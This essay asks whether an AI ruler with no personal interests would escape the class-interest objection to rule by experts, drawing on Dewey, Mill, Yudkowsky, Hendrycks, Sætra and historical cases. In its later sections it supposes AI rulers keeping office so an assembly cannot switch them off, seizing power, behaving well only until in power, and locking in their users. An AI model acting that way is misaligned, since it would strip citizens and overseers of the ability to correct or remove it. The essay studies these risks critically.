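# Whether an AI ruler without personal interests escapes the class-interest objection to rule by the competent

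## Rule by the competent and the objection from class interest

Epistocracy is political rule by those who know more or judge better, rather than by all citizens equally. The idea goes back at least to Plato, whose *Republic* has a class of trained guardians rule the city. The American philosopher David Estlund coined the word in *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), from the Greek *epistēmē* (knowledge), to name a view he argues against. The class-interest objection is an old complaint that competent rulers share interests that differ from the public's and will rule to serve their own. The people who developed it had human rulers in mind. Some writers now argue that an artificial intelligence would escape the objection because a machine has no wealth, status or family to advance. Judging their argument requires knowing exactly what the objection is, and its defenders have meant several different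 things by it.

Living defenders of epistocracy want something much milder than Plato did. Jason Brennan, the most prominent of them, lists several versions in *Against Democracy* (The National Interest), including a test of basic political knowledge that citizens must pass before they can vote, extra votes for those who pass one, and an "epistocratic veto", under which everyone elects the legislature but a council of competent people can override its laws. He insists that any reasonable version will spread power out and keep the usual checks and balances. An AI with supreme power would therefore resemble Plato's guardians more than anything on Brennan's list, though an AI with a veto over legislation would fit quite well.

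### The good-faith premise

The basic argument for epistocracy is short:

1. Some people judge political questions better than others.
2. Political outcomes are better when people with better judgment make the decisions.
3. Therefore the people with better judgment should rule.

Even critics of epistocracy often accept premise 1. Estlund (2019) writes in *Epistocratic Paternalism* that people are not, and never would be, "even roughly equal" in their ability to contribute competently to the decisions governments make. The political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) accepts less of the premise in *On Democracy*. He agrees that experts know more than others about many technical matters. But he argues that governing also means choosing ends and trading them off, such as a wilderness against the jobs of miners and timber-workers, and that no science settles such choices.

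Premise 2 has its own difficulty, which Estlund takes from Aristotle. A wise few may decide worse than a larger group that includes them, just as the best performer on a test would do worse alone than together with the next several. But this supports wide discussion more than equal votes, because the wise could listen to everybody and then vote by themselves.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, partly because knowledge does not obviously confer a right to command. Daniel Viehoff, in *Authority and Expertise*, calls the view that it does "the epistocratic claim", and Estlund, in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), answers it by asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" This is a serious problem for epistocracy, but it has nothing to do with anybody's interests, since even a perfectly public-spirited expert would face it.

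The class-interest objection targets a different gap in the argument, the rulers' motives. To get from better judgment to better outcomes for the public, the argument must also assume that the people with better judgment will use it for the public. Call this the good-faith premise. Dahl points out that advocates of rule by guardians "make not just one claim but two": that a ruling elite can have superior knowledge, and that its members can be so dedicated to the public good that others may safely give them sovereign power. Evidence for the first claim does not support the second. Similarly, a patient can trust a doctor's diagnosis without agreeing to let the doctor decide which treatment to impose.

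Estlund deliberately assumes that competent rulers will also have good intentions. He describes the better citizens as superior in "their wisdom and good faith", and then supposes, with Socrates, that people who know what is best will do it. Readers who doubt this can instead stipulate that the imagined rulers are public-spirited. The assumption is harmless for his purpose, because he wants to show that epistocracy fails even when the rulers mean well. He remarks in passing that education without good will "might only make a bad person more dangerous". Competence makes rulers more effective at whatever they are trying to do, so without the assumption of good faith, the argument for competent rulers can become an argument against them.

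Ten years earlier, in *Making Truth Safe for Democracy* (1993), Estlund wrote that rulers who know what ought to be done "may yet not try to do it", because special interests press on them and they are tempted to favour themselves. He did not think this objection was very deep, since the right circumstances, institutions and personal character can often keep the damage small. This leaves room for the argument about AI, because if temptation is a contingent fact about certain rulers, perhaps an engineer can build a ruler without it.

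### Dewey's class of experts

The American philosopher John Dewey gave the objection its best-known modern statement in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927). The book grew out of lectures he gave at Kenyon College in 1926. Schudson (2008) recounts that the lectures followed Dewey's favourable reviews of two books by Walter Lippmann, a journalist who thought the public could know little. Dewey was arguing against the suggestion that expert intellectuals should govern if the masses are incompetent.

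Dewey argues that experts excel at technical matters, administration and execution, all of which presuppose that somebody has already framed sensible general policies. Anyone who wants experts to frame the policies too must assume that those policies will be "both wise and benevolent", and Dewey thinks neither quality would last. The person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Experts who rule without hearing from the people they govern gradually lose touch with those people's needs and become "a class with private interests and private knowledge". Unless the masses can inform the experts, he concludes, the result can only be "an oligarchy managed in the interests of the few".

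Experts need not be wicked for this objection to apply, because their distance from everyone else is enough to make them a class with its own interests. Dewey says that experts "inevitably" become such a class, a strong claim that he supports with no example of a government by experts. The professional class he worried about was at least real. According to Peter Levine, in *The Rise of an Expert Class and Its Implications for Democracy*, the ratio of professionals in the United States doubled between 1870 and 1890, and more than 200 learned societies appeared in the same period. But the existence of a professional class is weak evidence about how it would govern.

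Dewey also conflates two charges. "Private knowledge" is a complaint about ignorance, and it still appears in the current literature. Gibbons (2022), in *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem*, reports María Pía Méndez's argument that a well-informed but homogeneous group of rulers would lack reliable information about what less informed citizens prefer. Better surveys might help with that, but they would not help with "private interests", because a ruler can know exactly what is hurting citizens and do nothing about it.

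In its strongest form, the class-interest objection is that people who rule by right of competence occupy a position other citizens do not, and people who share a position tend to share interests. Some of these interests conflict with the public's. When they do, citizens without power cannot correct the rulers, and the rulers' skill makes things worse by helping them get what they want and defend it plausibly. Dahl expects abuse within "a few years or a few generations", however worthy the first rulers are.

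*Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture* (2025) responds to the related fear that incumbents would use epistocratic institutions to empower their own supporters. It argues that incumbents would face obstacles, and that if the danger is serious anyway, it counts against many other institutions too. This seems right but incomplete. John Stuart Mill had already warned in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that a democratic majority can legislate for its own class just as an aristocracy can. Defenders of the class-interest objection therefore need to show that democracy restrains rulers in some way that epistocracy does not.

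### What the vote adds

Finlay Malcolm tries to identify that restraint in *Epistocracy and Public Interests*. His "Interests Argument", which he develops from Mill, has two premises. The first is that under universal suffrage, almost all groups have the right to vote. The second is that a group's right to vote gives rulers a significant motive to consider its interests. He concludes that universal suffrage gives rulers a significant motive to consider almost everyone's interests. Malcolm defends the second premise with what he calls the Depowering Reason: voters can remove rulers, so rulers who want to gain or keep power must cater to voters.

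Malcolm's most direct evidence comes from Germany. In 2002 the Elbe flooded a month before a federal election, and the government sent 45,000 soldiers and spent heavily on relief. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller, whose study Malcolm cites, estimated that the response raised the governing party's vote share in the affected regions by about 7 percentage points, and that about a quarter of this gain carried over to the 2005 election. Malcolm also points to the improvement in British women's legal position after they won the vote. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because much else changed over the same decades.

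Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, however, found that voters punish governments for things outside their control, including shark attacks, and judge the economy mainly by the last months before an election. If so, rulers have a motive to do what wins votes, which can differ from what is good for voters. Malcolm accepts much of this but replies that voters can still recognise large harms and benefits, and that a group with no vote lacks even this imperfect protection.

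Malcolm applies the argument to six forms of epistocracy and finds that only two keep the full benefit. In one, a lottery selects a representative sample of citizens, who receive training before they vote. In the other, officials work out how voters would have voted if they had been well informed, and that result counts. Plato's guardians fail, and so does a wise ruler whom the people elect once, for life. Restricted suffrage leaves some citizens unprotected, and plural voting weakens the protection.

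Simon Goldstein argues in *Epistocracy and the Commitment Problem* that universal suffrage lets elites credibly promise redistribution to the poor, because elites cannot easily take the vote back. Brennan's veto council would make that promise less credible by returning some of the voters' authority to people whose preferences systematically diverge from the median voter's. Goldstein treats the size of this effect as an open empirical question.

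The Depowering Reason works only on rulers who want power. Elections leave that desire in place but make satisfying it depend on the public. A ruler who did not care about losing office would feel no electoral pressure and would need some other reason, such as benevolence, to look after the people it governed. Indifference to power therefore has drawbacks as well as advantages, at least in a ruler whom voters can still remove.

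### Three explanations of one tax decision

Suppose a council of nine experts must raise a fixed sum of money, either by increasing the tax on large incomes or by putting a sales tax on everyday goods. The income tax would be better for the public as a whole, but the council chooses the sales tax. A critic says that the experts have ruled for their class, which could mean three different things.

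The simplest explanation is that the members have personal interests, meaning things they stand to gain as individuals, such as wealth, status or advantages for their families. All nine earn large salaries and would lose a good deal to the income tax, so they vote against it. Their selfishness produces this result only because the council is also unrepresentative. As Estlund observes, if the powerful were a large enough random sample of the population with respect to interests, their selfish votes would favour no particular set of interests. If the council's members were exempt from both taxes, this reason for the decision would disappear.

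Suppose now that the members are exempt, live modestly and have no heirs. The income tax needs fresh approval every year from an elected assembly, which might use the occasion to trim the council's powers. The sales tax renews automatically, so the members choose it to keep the council safe. This is an interest of office, meaning a reason to keep or enlarge power that comes from holding the position. If nine other people replaced the members, they would have the same reason. The German sociologist Robert Michels described something similar in 1911. The encyclopedia entry *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* summarises his view that even labour parties committed to mass democracy fell under cliques with an interest in "the perpetuation and growth of the organization itself". Mill, borrowing a term from Jeremy Bentham, lists several interests of this sort among the "sinister interests" of kings and aristocracies,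 including their interest in permitting no criticism that might threaten their power.

An interest of office can arise without any love of power. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because doing so helps to achieve another goal. Suppose the chair of the council has a single final goal, to end child poverty. She can do more about child poverty in office than out of it, so she acquires the instrumental goal of keeping the council in power. She may accept a worse tax this year to keep it there, though she gains nothing for herself. If a more capable successor with the same final goal were available, she would no longer have a reason to stay, whereas a chair who enjoyed power for its own sake would still want to. Someone who saw only the tax vote could not tell which kind of chair she was.

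In the remaining case, the council members have no private stake in the vote, since they pay neither tax, and no attachment to office, since they would all resign if asked. But they were trained to measure success by total output, and none of them has ever lived on a low wage. They weigh the economic cost of the income tax carefully and the hardship of poor households hardly at all, and they sincerely believe that the sales tax is best for everyone. This is unselfish partiality. High earners are then the council's human constituency, the group of people whose interests its goals serve, although nobody on the council set out to serve them. The vote would change only if the members came to care about or notice different things, not if their tenure were guaranteed or their pay were cut.

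Mill did not believe that the governing classes in the British Parliament of his day intended to sacrifice the working classes, and he even credited them with considerable sacrifices on the workers' behalf. Yet he doubted that more than a few members ever looked at a question "with the eyes of a working man". He thought that nearly every leading member of both Houses was convinced that the employers were right about strikes. Estlund makes a similar point about epistocracy, arguing that a group's race, class and gender can bias its decisions even if everyone in it acts with good will.

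Real rulers can exhibit all three at once, and one can lead to another. Mill believed that power breeds selfishness in people who had little of it before: "Finding themselves worshipped by others, they become worshippers of themselves". This is a claim about human psychology and may not apply to a ruler of another kind. Suppose a ruler has no personal interests and never acquires any. It will not choose the sales tax to protect its own income, but it is a further question whether it also avoids the interest of office and unselfish partiality.

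## The argument that an engineered ruler has no interests of its own

Whether a machine could be a ruler without personal interests depends partly on where human selfishness comes from. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American AI theorist, gave an early and detailed argument that a machine would not share it. He was planning how to build AI that reliably benefits people, not writing about government, but one job he imagines for such an AI is to act as an "operating system" for all the matter in a solar system, which would effectively make it a ruler.

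Applied to rulers, the argument runs as follows:

1. People favour themselves, their families and their allies, and enjoy power when they get it, because natural selection favoured ancestors who did.
2. These traits are complex adaptations. They do not follow from intelligence, and they do not appear in a mind by accident.
3. Engineers design an AI, and natural selection plays no part.
4. Therefore an AI will lack these traits unless somebody builds them in.
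5. A ruler that lacks them has no personal interests, so the class-interest objection does not apply to it.

Yudkowsky defends the first four steps, and later writers on politics supply something like the fifth.

### A mind with no self at the centre

Yudkowsky calls any system of goals selfish if it centres on whoever has it, so the term covers more than extreme cases such as letting twenty strangers die to save yourself. He sees no reason to expect an evolved animal to have any other kind of goals, because natural selection works mainly on individuals. Kindness to children, close relatives and trading partners fits this account because it helped the individuals who showed it. Human goals have much the same structure in everyone, he says, but they contain the variable "I", which refers to a different person in each case. On this account, favouritism towards family, which worries critics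 of ruling classes as much as greed does, has the same source as greed.

An AI could do without a variable for its own welfare. A young AI of the kind Yudkowsky has in mind, if asked about its own welfare, would reply, "The welfare of what?" An older one would understand the question but would be no more persuaded to value its own welfare. Such an AI would still represent itself and look after its parts, since faster code might help it to help people. Yudkowsky compares this to his attitude to his computer, which many of his plans depend on but which he does not value for its own sake.

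An engineered ruler with no interests of its own would be quite unlike the usual ideal of a selfless official. An official who gives up wealth may still want it and may eventually give in. Yudkowsky agrees that trying to suppress selfishness in a mind that already had it would be hopeless, especially if the mind could rewrite itself. He thinks an engineered mind would have no selfishness to suppress, because a self-centred goal system is "something that's added, not something that's taken away".

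Yudkowsky argues that if any mind that can think about itself comes to value itself, it would value its goal system, the part that does the valuing. People value their whole selves, which makes sense if natural selection shaped what they value, since whole people are what reproduce. He also rejects the idea that every intelligent being must seek its own pleasure and avoid its own pain. He regards pleasure and pain as a crude form of feedback that evolution gave to animals long before any of them could reason about their mistakes. An AI would not need to feel pain to respond to an injury or a mistake. If it slipped on a banana peel, it could work out what had distracted it and pay more attention next time. If it broke a toe, it could decide to rest the toe so that it could cross other rooms later.

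### Why power corrupts people

Corruption often involves self-deception as well as greed, and Yudkowsky also has an evolutionary explanation for this. He imagines four equally able people who want to be chief of a tribe twenty thousand years ago. The first openly says he wants the perks, and nobody supports him. The second wants to serve the tribe but expects to do about as well as anyone else, which gives people little reason to choose him. The third wants to serve the tribe and believes, honestly but wrongly, that he will do far better than his rivals. The fourth wants the perks and lies about her abilities, but her neighbours are good at spotting liars. The third candidate therefore has the advantage. Over many generations, selection favours people who seek power and sincerely believe they are seeking it for others.

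If this is right, a human ruler's sincerity is weak evidence for the good-faith premise, the assumption that competent rulers will use their judgment for the public's benefit. An AI without this history would have no particular tendency to flatter itself. Yudkowsky writes that it would be as likely to bias its beliefs in favour of a tadpole in some puddle as in its own favour.

Yudkowsky's *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) extends the argument to what happens after the candidate wins. He suggests that revolutionaries begin by believing themselves morally better than the corrupt people in charge and end up corrupt themselves. They don't plan this, but have inherited the tendency from ancestors who did the same and left descendants. He recommends a rule against cheating to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when the tribe would benefit, because people run on "corrupted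 hardware" that may be what makes the benefit seem real. In his view, a Friendly AI, meaning one whose goals are reliably good for people, would not need the rule. He compares power corrupting such an AI to the AI "starting to bleed red blood".

Yudkowsky thinks people should follow rules against sacrificing one person to save five, but he would not be alarmed if a well-designed AI judged the sacrifice right. The rule against seizing power also exists because people are corruptible. A truly incorruptible AI would therefore have less reason than a person to refuse power when it expected to do good with it, although Yudkowsky adds that a single AI living among humans would have other things to consider, such as what people might learn from its example. This weaker restraint is awkward for anyone who wants to put an AI in government, because citizens would have to take the AI's incorruptibility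 on trust, and a corrupt ruler would also tell them that it had taken power for their benefit.

### The argument in political theory

Henrik Skaug Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, applies similar reasoning to government. The usual case for rule by technical experts rests partly on the claim that people pursue their personal interests even when their job is to pursue the public's, but this is also true of the experts. Sætra calls objections based on the experts' human flaws, including Estlund's worry about the biases of a privileged group, the "technocrats are people, too" arguments. He thinks several of the standard objections apply more easily to people than to computers. If power corrupts, he says, AI has the advantage of lacking a morally corruptible nature.

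To test the idea, Sætra imagines a society that finds a box of unknown origin that accepts goals and constraints and produces policies. In rigorous tests the box does much better than human experts, though nobody can work out how. Sætra thinks people might come to trust it, and that no particular group would have a reason to object to its rule.

A real AI, however, has makers, and Sætra accepts that putting it in power also, in a sense, puts them in power. He cites the observation that most of these companies and individuals have clear profit-maximising goals. He therefore wants human oversight, backup systems and a democratic process for choosing society's fundamental values. His AI works out how to reach goals that citizens set. This partly answers Dahl's point that no science can settle which ends to pursue, but it does so by giving the AI much less authority than Plato gave the guardians.

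Even the box could produce policies that favoured the rich year after year if the society told it to maximise national income, and the poor would then have an excellent reason to object. Its unknown origin guarantees only that no known maker is using it for private gain.

In *The Perfect Politician*, Theodore Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University in Spain, imagines an "algocrat" that reads everything ever digitised and governs by its own judgments about justice and the common good. It considers citizens' preferences but decides for itself which of them deserve weight. Lechterman uses it to test the view that democracy matters because unequal power creates social hierarchy. The algocrat "would not live among us as a member of human society", he writes, and would not demand privileges as perks of power. It might therefore escape the objection about social hierarchy, which defeats the case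 for rule by any dictator or plutocrat.

Lechterman does not recommend algocracy, and he lists several practical worries about it, including the possibility that advanced AIs will develop a survival instinct. He also says that automated politicians are hard to bribe but that current AI is vulnerable to hacking and manipulation. To bribe a human minister, a lobbyist has to offer something the minister wants, but a lobbyist who can alter an AI ruler's instructions or data could make it serve the lobbyist's interests even if it has none of its own.

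*AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy* (2025), by Sean Donahue, a philosopher at the Australian National University, makes the widest claim, that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to rule by AI. Donahue uses this result to look for a deeper fault in epistocracy, not to advocate rule by AI. He defines AI epistocracy as rule by an AI that is more likely to make correct decisions than any humans, individually or collectively. This definition answers much of the class-interest objection because it already includes much of the good-faith premise. A ruler that knew the right policy and chose another for its own benefit would not be making correct decisions. Whether anybody could produce such a ruler is an open question, as it is for Estlund's well-meaning experts.

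The blogger Matthew Adelstein, who publishes as Bentham's Bulldog, argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) that AIs should eventually make most high-stakes decisions because they could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. His argument about virtue closely resembles Yudkowsky's. He argues that evolution shaped people without foresight or moral aims, whereas developers build AIs with moral directives in mind, so AIs could be much more compassionate and scrupulous. He suspects that he would already prefer the decisions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough for the job.

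He argues that people should hand over power only when they have strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming, and when the AIs have stable preferences and a record of good decisions in less important roles, such as running a company. He also worries that companies or governments will build AIs to promote their own narrow interests, so he suggests requiring leading models from rival developers to agree before they receive power. This would help against a developer that had rigged its own model, but less so if the developers shared a blind spot.

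Bentham's Bulldog's proposal also brings back the interests that an engineered ruler was supposed to lack. He thinks one of the more promising ways to hand over power is to give political and economic rights to digital minds, which he treats as beings with welfare of their own. There could be so many of them that they would end up making nearly all decisions. But a being with welfare can gain and lose things as an individual, so these rulers might have personal interests. He expects AIs to be more likely than humans to count the interests of digital minds, and he estimates that at least billions of such beings would benefit for every human who lost political power. He may be right about what morality requires, but the class-interest objection is about rulers who share a position with one part of the population and are especially likely to look after that part. His defence has to be that the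 AIs would be virtuous enough to treat everyone fairly.

### Unselfish rulers and public-spirited ones

Yudkowsky never thought that an AI's lack of selfishness would make it safe. In 2001 he wrote that the harm from failing to make AI friendly could be "arbitrarily large" and that the future of humanity was at stake. He thought an AI might even try to exterminate humanity, though it would not make speeches about how humans had had their time. Bryan Caplan (2016), an economist who was debating the danger with him, reproduces a later summary of Yudkowsky's position, in which a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips, "doesn't hate you but you're made out of atoms" that it can use. Caplan agreed at least that AIs are "not automatically nice".

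The paperclip maximiser has no greed, vanity or family to favour, but it would be a terrible ruler. So the first four steps of the argument show at most that an engineered ruler would lack one common reason for betraying the public, which is not enough to establish the good-faith premise. Yudkowsky understood this, and most of his document is about how to build in the concern for people that he did not expect to arise by itself.

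Yudkowsky's account of friendship shows why an AI's good behaviour before it takes power might be misleading. Any intelligent agent, even one that wants to build a 200-foot cheesecake, has reason to cooperate with approximate equals, because they have things it wants and could hurt it. But programmers would have to deliberately give an AI loyalty that outlasts its usefulness. Without such loyalty, he writes, an AI might "pension us off", giving people 1 percent of the galaxy and keeping the rest.

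Bentham's Bulldog proposes a roughly similar division as a fair compromise. Humans would keep the solar system and a large share of resources, and AIs would decide how to use the rest of the cosmos for moral ends. A generous ruler and an indifferent one could therefore offer much the same terms, so people would have trouble telling from the offer which kind of ruler had made it.

Suppose an AI replaces the nine experts on the council that had to choose between an income tax and a sales tax. It draws no salary and has no heirs, so it will not choose the sales tax to protect its own income. That is an improvement, but part of the class-interest objection remains. The AI may still choose the sales tax to avoid facing the elected assembly every year, because the assembly could switch it off and it could then do little for its goals. This would be an interest of office. Instrumental convergence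 is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share such reasons.

Yudkowsky gives a partial answer, using the example of retaliation. An AI might find it useful to hit back at someone who had punched it, but it would not need a separate desire for revenge. It could decide each time whether hitting back served its final goals, and a Friendly AI would never do so at the expense of the people it was meant to help. An AI could decide whether to hold on to power in the same way. This is reassuring only if its final goals are right, since an AI with the wrong goals would make the same calculation and stay in office to pursue them.

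The AI could also be partial without being selfish. If its developers had trained it to measure success by total output, it would neglect poor households, as the sincere experts did. Sætra notes that human faults often reappear in algorithms as bias and discrimination. Developers who want to avoid this must still decide whose values the AI should follow. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, discusses having an AI simulate a "moral parliament". Each moral theory would have delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true, for example 40 percent for utilitarianism and 30 percent each for Kantianism and virtue ethics. Bentham's Bulldog considers a similar parliament for the case where there are no moral facts, but he would allot seats according to what people would believe after ideal reflection. The two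 rules for allotting seats could produce different laws, so somebody has to choose between the rules, and the AI's lack of personal interests does not settle that choice.

The claim that selfishness is too complex to appear by accident fits human selfishness, which is complicated because other instincts keep it within bounds. But it does little to rule out a simpler kind. Yudkowsky warns that an AI with self-valuation as its only final goal would be selfish "like a bacterium is selfish". He also concedes that malfunctions which make an AI value some part of itself may be more frequent than those which make it value a tadpole. An AI might come to value its internal indicator of success more than the success itself. He reasonably expects a well-built AI to recognise this as a design flaw, but this safeguard depends on the AI already being well built.

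Engineering has also changed since 2001, when Yudkowsky could imagine programmers designing an AI's goals directly and argued that complex adaptations "don't materialize in source code". Developers now train large models on enormous quantities of human writing, much of it about people protecting their incomes, helping their children and clinging to office. A model that learns to imitate people might acquire some of these goals without an evolutionary history, whether or not its designers intended it. Yudkowsky's evolutionary story may also be partly wrong. Hunter-gatherer bands tend to be more egalitarian than farming societies, so selection may have had fewer powerful chiefs to act on than he first supposed. If people learn part of their taste for power from their culture, a machine could learn it from that culture's writing.

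### Competition and domestication

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks challenges the assumption that natural selection plays no part in making an AI. Selection can operate, even without genes, wherever things vary, pass on their features and differ in how well they spread. AI systems vary, developers base new ones on old ones, and companies and armies abandon those that lose to rivals. Hendrycks argues that this competition will favour AIs that take over human roles, deceive others and gain power. An organisation that refused to use such systems would risk losing ground to one that did.

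A system can behave selfishly without having interests of its own. Suppose two companies sell AI administrators to city governments. One company's system recommends a competitor whenever the competitor would serve the city better. The other company's system never does, and it stores the city's records in a form that is hard to transfer. Ten years later, most cities may well be using the second system, even if no engineer intended this and the system places no value on its own survival. Examining its final goals would reveal no selfishness.

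In 2001 Yudkowsky considered a milder case, in which developers breed AIs by testing many variants and keeping the best. He replied that selfishness would not help a variant solve a cognitive test, so the likely result was an AI whose final goal was to solve whatever problem it faced. He added that selection for self-serving beliefs would require a setting with competition, lying and something like a face that others can read, and that such a setting could not arise by accident. This is a good answer for laboratory tests, but it is less convincing for a market in which AI systems compete to impress the people who choose between them.

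The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich answer Hendrycks differently, arguing that AI development may resemble domestication more than natural selection. Wolves evolved under pressures that nobody controlled, but the people who bred dogs from them could favour friendly, obedient animals. Developers and customers can likewise choose docile AIs, and even fierce commercial competition need not reward selfish traits if buyers do not want them. Boudry and Friederich accept, however, that AIs which reproduced and competed without human supervision could be very dangerous.

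The comparison with domestication weakens Hendrycks's argument considerably, because it shows that competition need not produce selfish machines. But breeders choose traits that suit themselves, and a sheepdog is bred to obey the shepherd rather than to serve the sheep. If a company or a government selects an AI ruler for obedience, the ruler may have no selfish traits and still govern in the interest of whoever selected it, a danger Sætra raised about the makers of AI. To prevent this, citizens would have to select the ruler's traits themselves, or at least control the people who did.

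People would also need to keep control of the selection. Breeders can continue selecting only while they can reject unwanted animals, and citizens might be unable to reject a ruler once it held supreme power. Competition would also matter less then, because the ruler would have no rivals. Its character would depend largely on how people had selected it before it took power.

### Objections that do not depend on motives

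Even if all these difficulties were solved and an AI ruler governed for everyone, it might still dominate the people it ruled. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) distinguishes objections to the results of epistocratic approaches from objections that hold whatever the results are, and domination is one of the latter. Robert Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, makes this objection using Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom, on which one agent dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Sparrow argues that even an AI guaranteed never to want to harm people would dominate them, because it could harm them if it did want to. On this theory, people subject to power are free only if they can contest its use and, in the end, stop it. He admits that a ruler that will never want to do harm pushes republican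 intuitions to their limits, and someone who cares only about how well people's lives go may not share those intuitions. His argument also assumes a superintelligence that humans cannot restrain, so it is weaker against Sætra's limited AI, provided that the human controls work. But it is a serious objection to a supreme ruler, and removing the ruler's selfishness does not answer it, because the ruler would still have the same power.

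Donahue's Collective Moral Achievement Objection is that no form of epistocracy gives a people, as opposed to its individual members, adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. Citizens who argue for years about a cruel punishment and finally vote to abolish it have done something good together, but they would only have gained a better law if an AI ruler had abolished it for them, however pure its motives. Lechterman describes a related worry, that people would feel alienated from a social world they had not made, but he is unsure how much weight to give it, since many people might accept the loss in exchange for much less injustice. The victims of the cruel punishment would presumably be among them. Donahue's objection is also weaker where citizens still choose society's basic values, as they would under Sætra's scheme, because they could then claim some of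 the credit for what the AI did on their instructions.

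## Human rulers who were denied family or property

No state has ever had a ruler who lacked personal interests from the start, but several have tried to remove such interests from people in power by forbidding them to own property, marry or leave anything to their children. These people kept their human desires, so their behaviour cannot prove what an AI would do in their place. But it can help distinguish personal interests from those that come with the office. If a rule removes an official's family interests and he still fights to keep his position, he must have other reasons for wanting it.

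### Plato's guardians and Aristotle's reply

Plato's *Republic* describes at the end of Book III how the guardians of the ideal city should live. They may own only what is absolutely necessary, and none of them may have a house or store that others cannot enter. The citizens give them a fixed wage that covers the year's expenses and no more. They live together like soldiers in a camp. Plato also relies on the guardians' long education, but he thinks their living conditions must not "tempt them to prey upon the other citizens". He argues that a guardian with his own land and money would become a landlord and then an enemy of the people he was supposed to protect.

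Book V extends the rule to families. Male and female guardians have no private households, and nurses bring up the children together so that parents cannot tell which are theirs. Plato wants the guardians to have children, so *Plato Meets Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post that compares the guardians with an AI ruler, is wrong that they may not procreate. He argues that this arrangement unites the guardians, because people who call all the same things "mine" have little to fight over. He adds that if the guardians never quarrel among themselves, the rest of the city will not split into factions either.

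These restrictions are aimed at personal interest. They do not weaken the guardians' hold on office, since the guardians rule permanently and the other citizens cannot dismiss them. Plato did not expect the arrangement to last. In Book VIII, a later and worse generation of guardians divides the land and houses among themselves and enslaves the people they used to protect.

In *Politics*, Aristotle doubts that the arrangement would work even at first. He argues that people mostly look after what is their own, and that what is shared by the most people gets the least care. A household with many servants is often worse served than one with a few, because each servant leaves the work to the others. Likewise, a guardian with a thousand sons who are equally everyone else's sons will neglect them all. Plato hoped that affection would spread from the family to the whole city, but Aristotle thinks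 it would become "watery", like a little sweet wine in a lot of water.

This is a good objection to the idea that removing private attachments leaves public spirit. But it rests on a claim about human affection, and Aristotle himself says nature implanted self-love in us. An engineer who could build a mind without self-love might also be able to build one that cared about a million people without caring less about each one.

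Aristotle also denies that private property causes the evils Plato blames on it. He attributes them to "the wickedness of human nature", and remarks that people who hold things in common quarrel much more than people who don't. This is only an impression, and he admits that few people live that way. On families, he argues that because children look like their parents, some guardians would work out which children were theirs.

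His other complaints would apply even to guardians who were selfless and poor. He says that Plato's city contains two hostile states, with the guardians as "a mere occupying garrison", and that it is dangerous for the same people always to rule.

### The Mamluks of Egypt

Francis Fukuyama's *The Origins of Political Order* (2011) treats Plato's problem as one that every state has to solve. Officials tend to use public power to help relatives and friends, and rulers have tried many ways to stop them. A review of the book quotes Fukuyama on the "permanent tensions" between kinship ties and obligations to a wider political order, which help explain why Muslim dynasties relied on slave soldiers. In Egypt, one of Fukuyama's cases, these soldiers, called mamluks, took over the government and ruled from 1250 to 1517.

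Lisa Blaydes, a political scientist at Stanford, describes the mamluk system in *Land, Property Rights and Institutional Durability in Medieval Egypt* (2018). Traders brought enslaved boys from abroad, and the army trained them together in Egypt. Mamluks could marry, have children and grow rich. But only men of foreign origin who had come up through slavery could belong to the ruling military class, so a mamluk's sons could not follow him into it. The state paid a mamluk with an *iqta'*, a temporary right to the taxes from a piece of land. It could take the grant back, and his children could not inherit it. Most mamluks lived in Cairo, preferred their own Turkic language to Arabic, and moved between land grants so often that they rarely formed local ties.

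Fathers found a way around the rule. A commander could return his grant to the army office, buy the same land as private property, and turn it into a religious endowment with his descendants as hereditary administrators. The state could easily seize private land, but it needed judges' consent to seize an endowment, which gave endowments some protection, though some judges took bribes. Religious scholars approved of the practice, and the endowments paid for many of their institutions.

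Blaydes measures the result by comparing land surveys from 1376 and 1480. Land classed purely as *iqta'* fell from about 692,000 feddans (a feddan is roughly 1.6 acres) to about 65,000, while land classed purely as endowment rose from about 76,000 to 162,000. These figures overstate the loss of *iqta'* land because many settlements had a mixed status by 1480. If every settlement with any *iqta'* land is counted in full, the total fell only from 834,000 feddans to 823,000. Endowments, counted the same way, rose from 143,000 to 806,000. Of about 500 settlements that were purely *iqta'* in 1376, roughly two-thirds contained endowed land a century later.

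She argues that commanders who did this acted sensibly for their families but slowly destroyed the tax base that paid for the army. The rule against inheritance may have encouraged them, because a man whose sons could never be mamluks had less reason to care what became of the regime after his death.

Blaydes accepts that losing the spice trade to the Portuguese probably also contributed to the decline. She is less convincing about the Black Death. She points out that the worst outbreak came about thirty years before the first survey, but plague returned several times and its effects on farming could have lasted for decades. Some of the land that left the sultan's own domain may also have stayed with the state, since a bureau that paid the royal troops had almost no land in 1376 and at least 336,000 feddans in 1480.

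Fukuyama's explanation, which Blaydes quotes, is that a nobility lasting one generation worked against "the basic imperatives of human biology". If so, this part of the story offers little evidence about a ruler that has no biology. But mamluks also fought each other for power, and a childless commander had as much reason as a father to fear a rival on the throne. Humphreys (2005), in *The Politics of the Mamluk Sultanate*, calls the sultanate "a truly Hobbesian world" in which the losers often lost their lives. Baybars, one of its most successful sultans, took the throne in 1260 after he and other conspirators murdered his predecessor. The regime was then ten years old, and the great shift of land into endowments had not yet happened.

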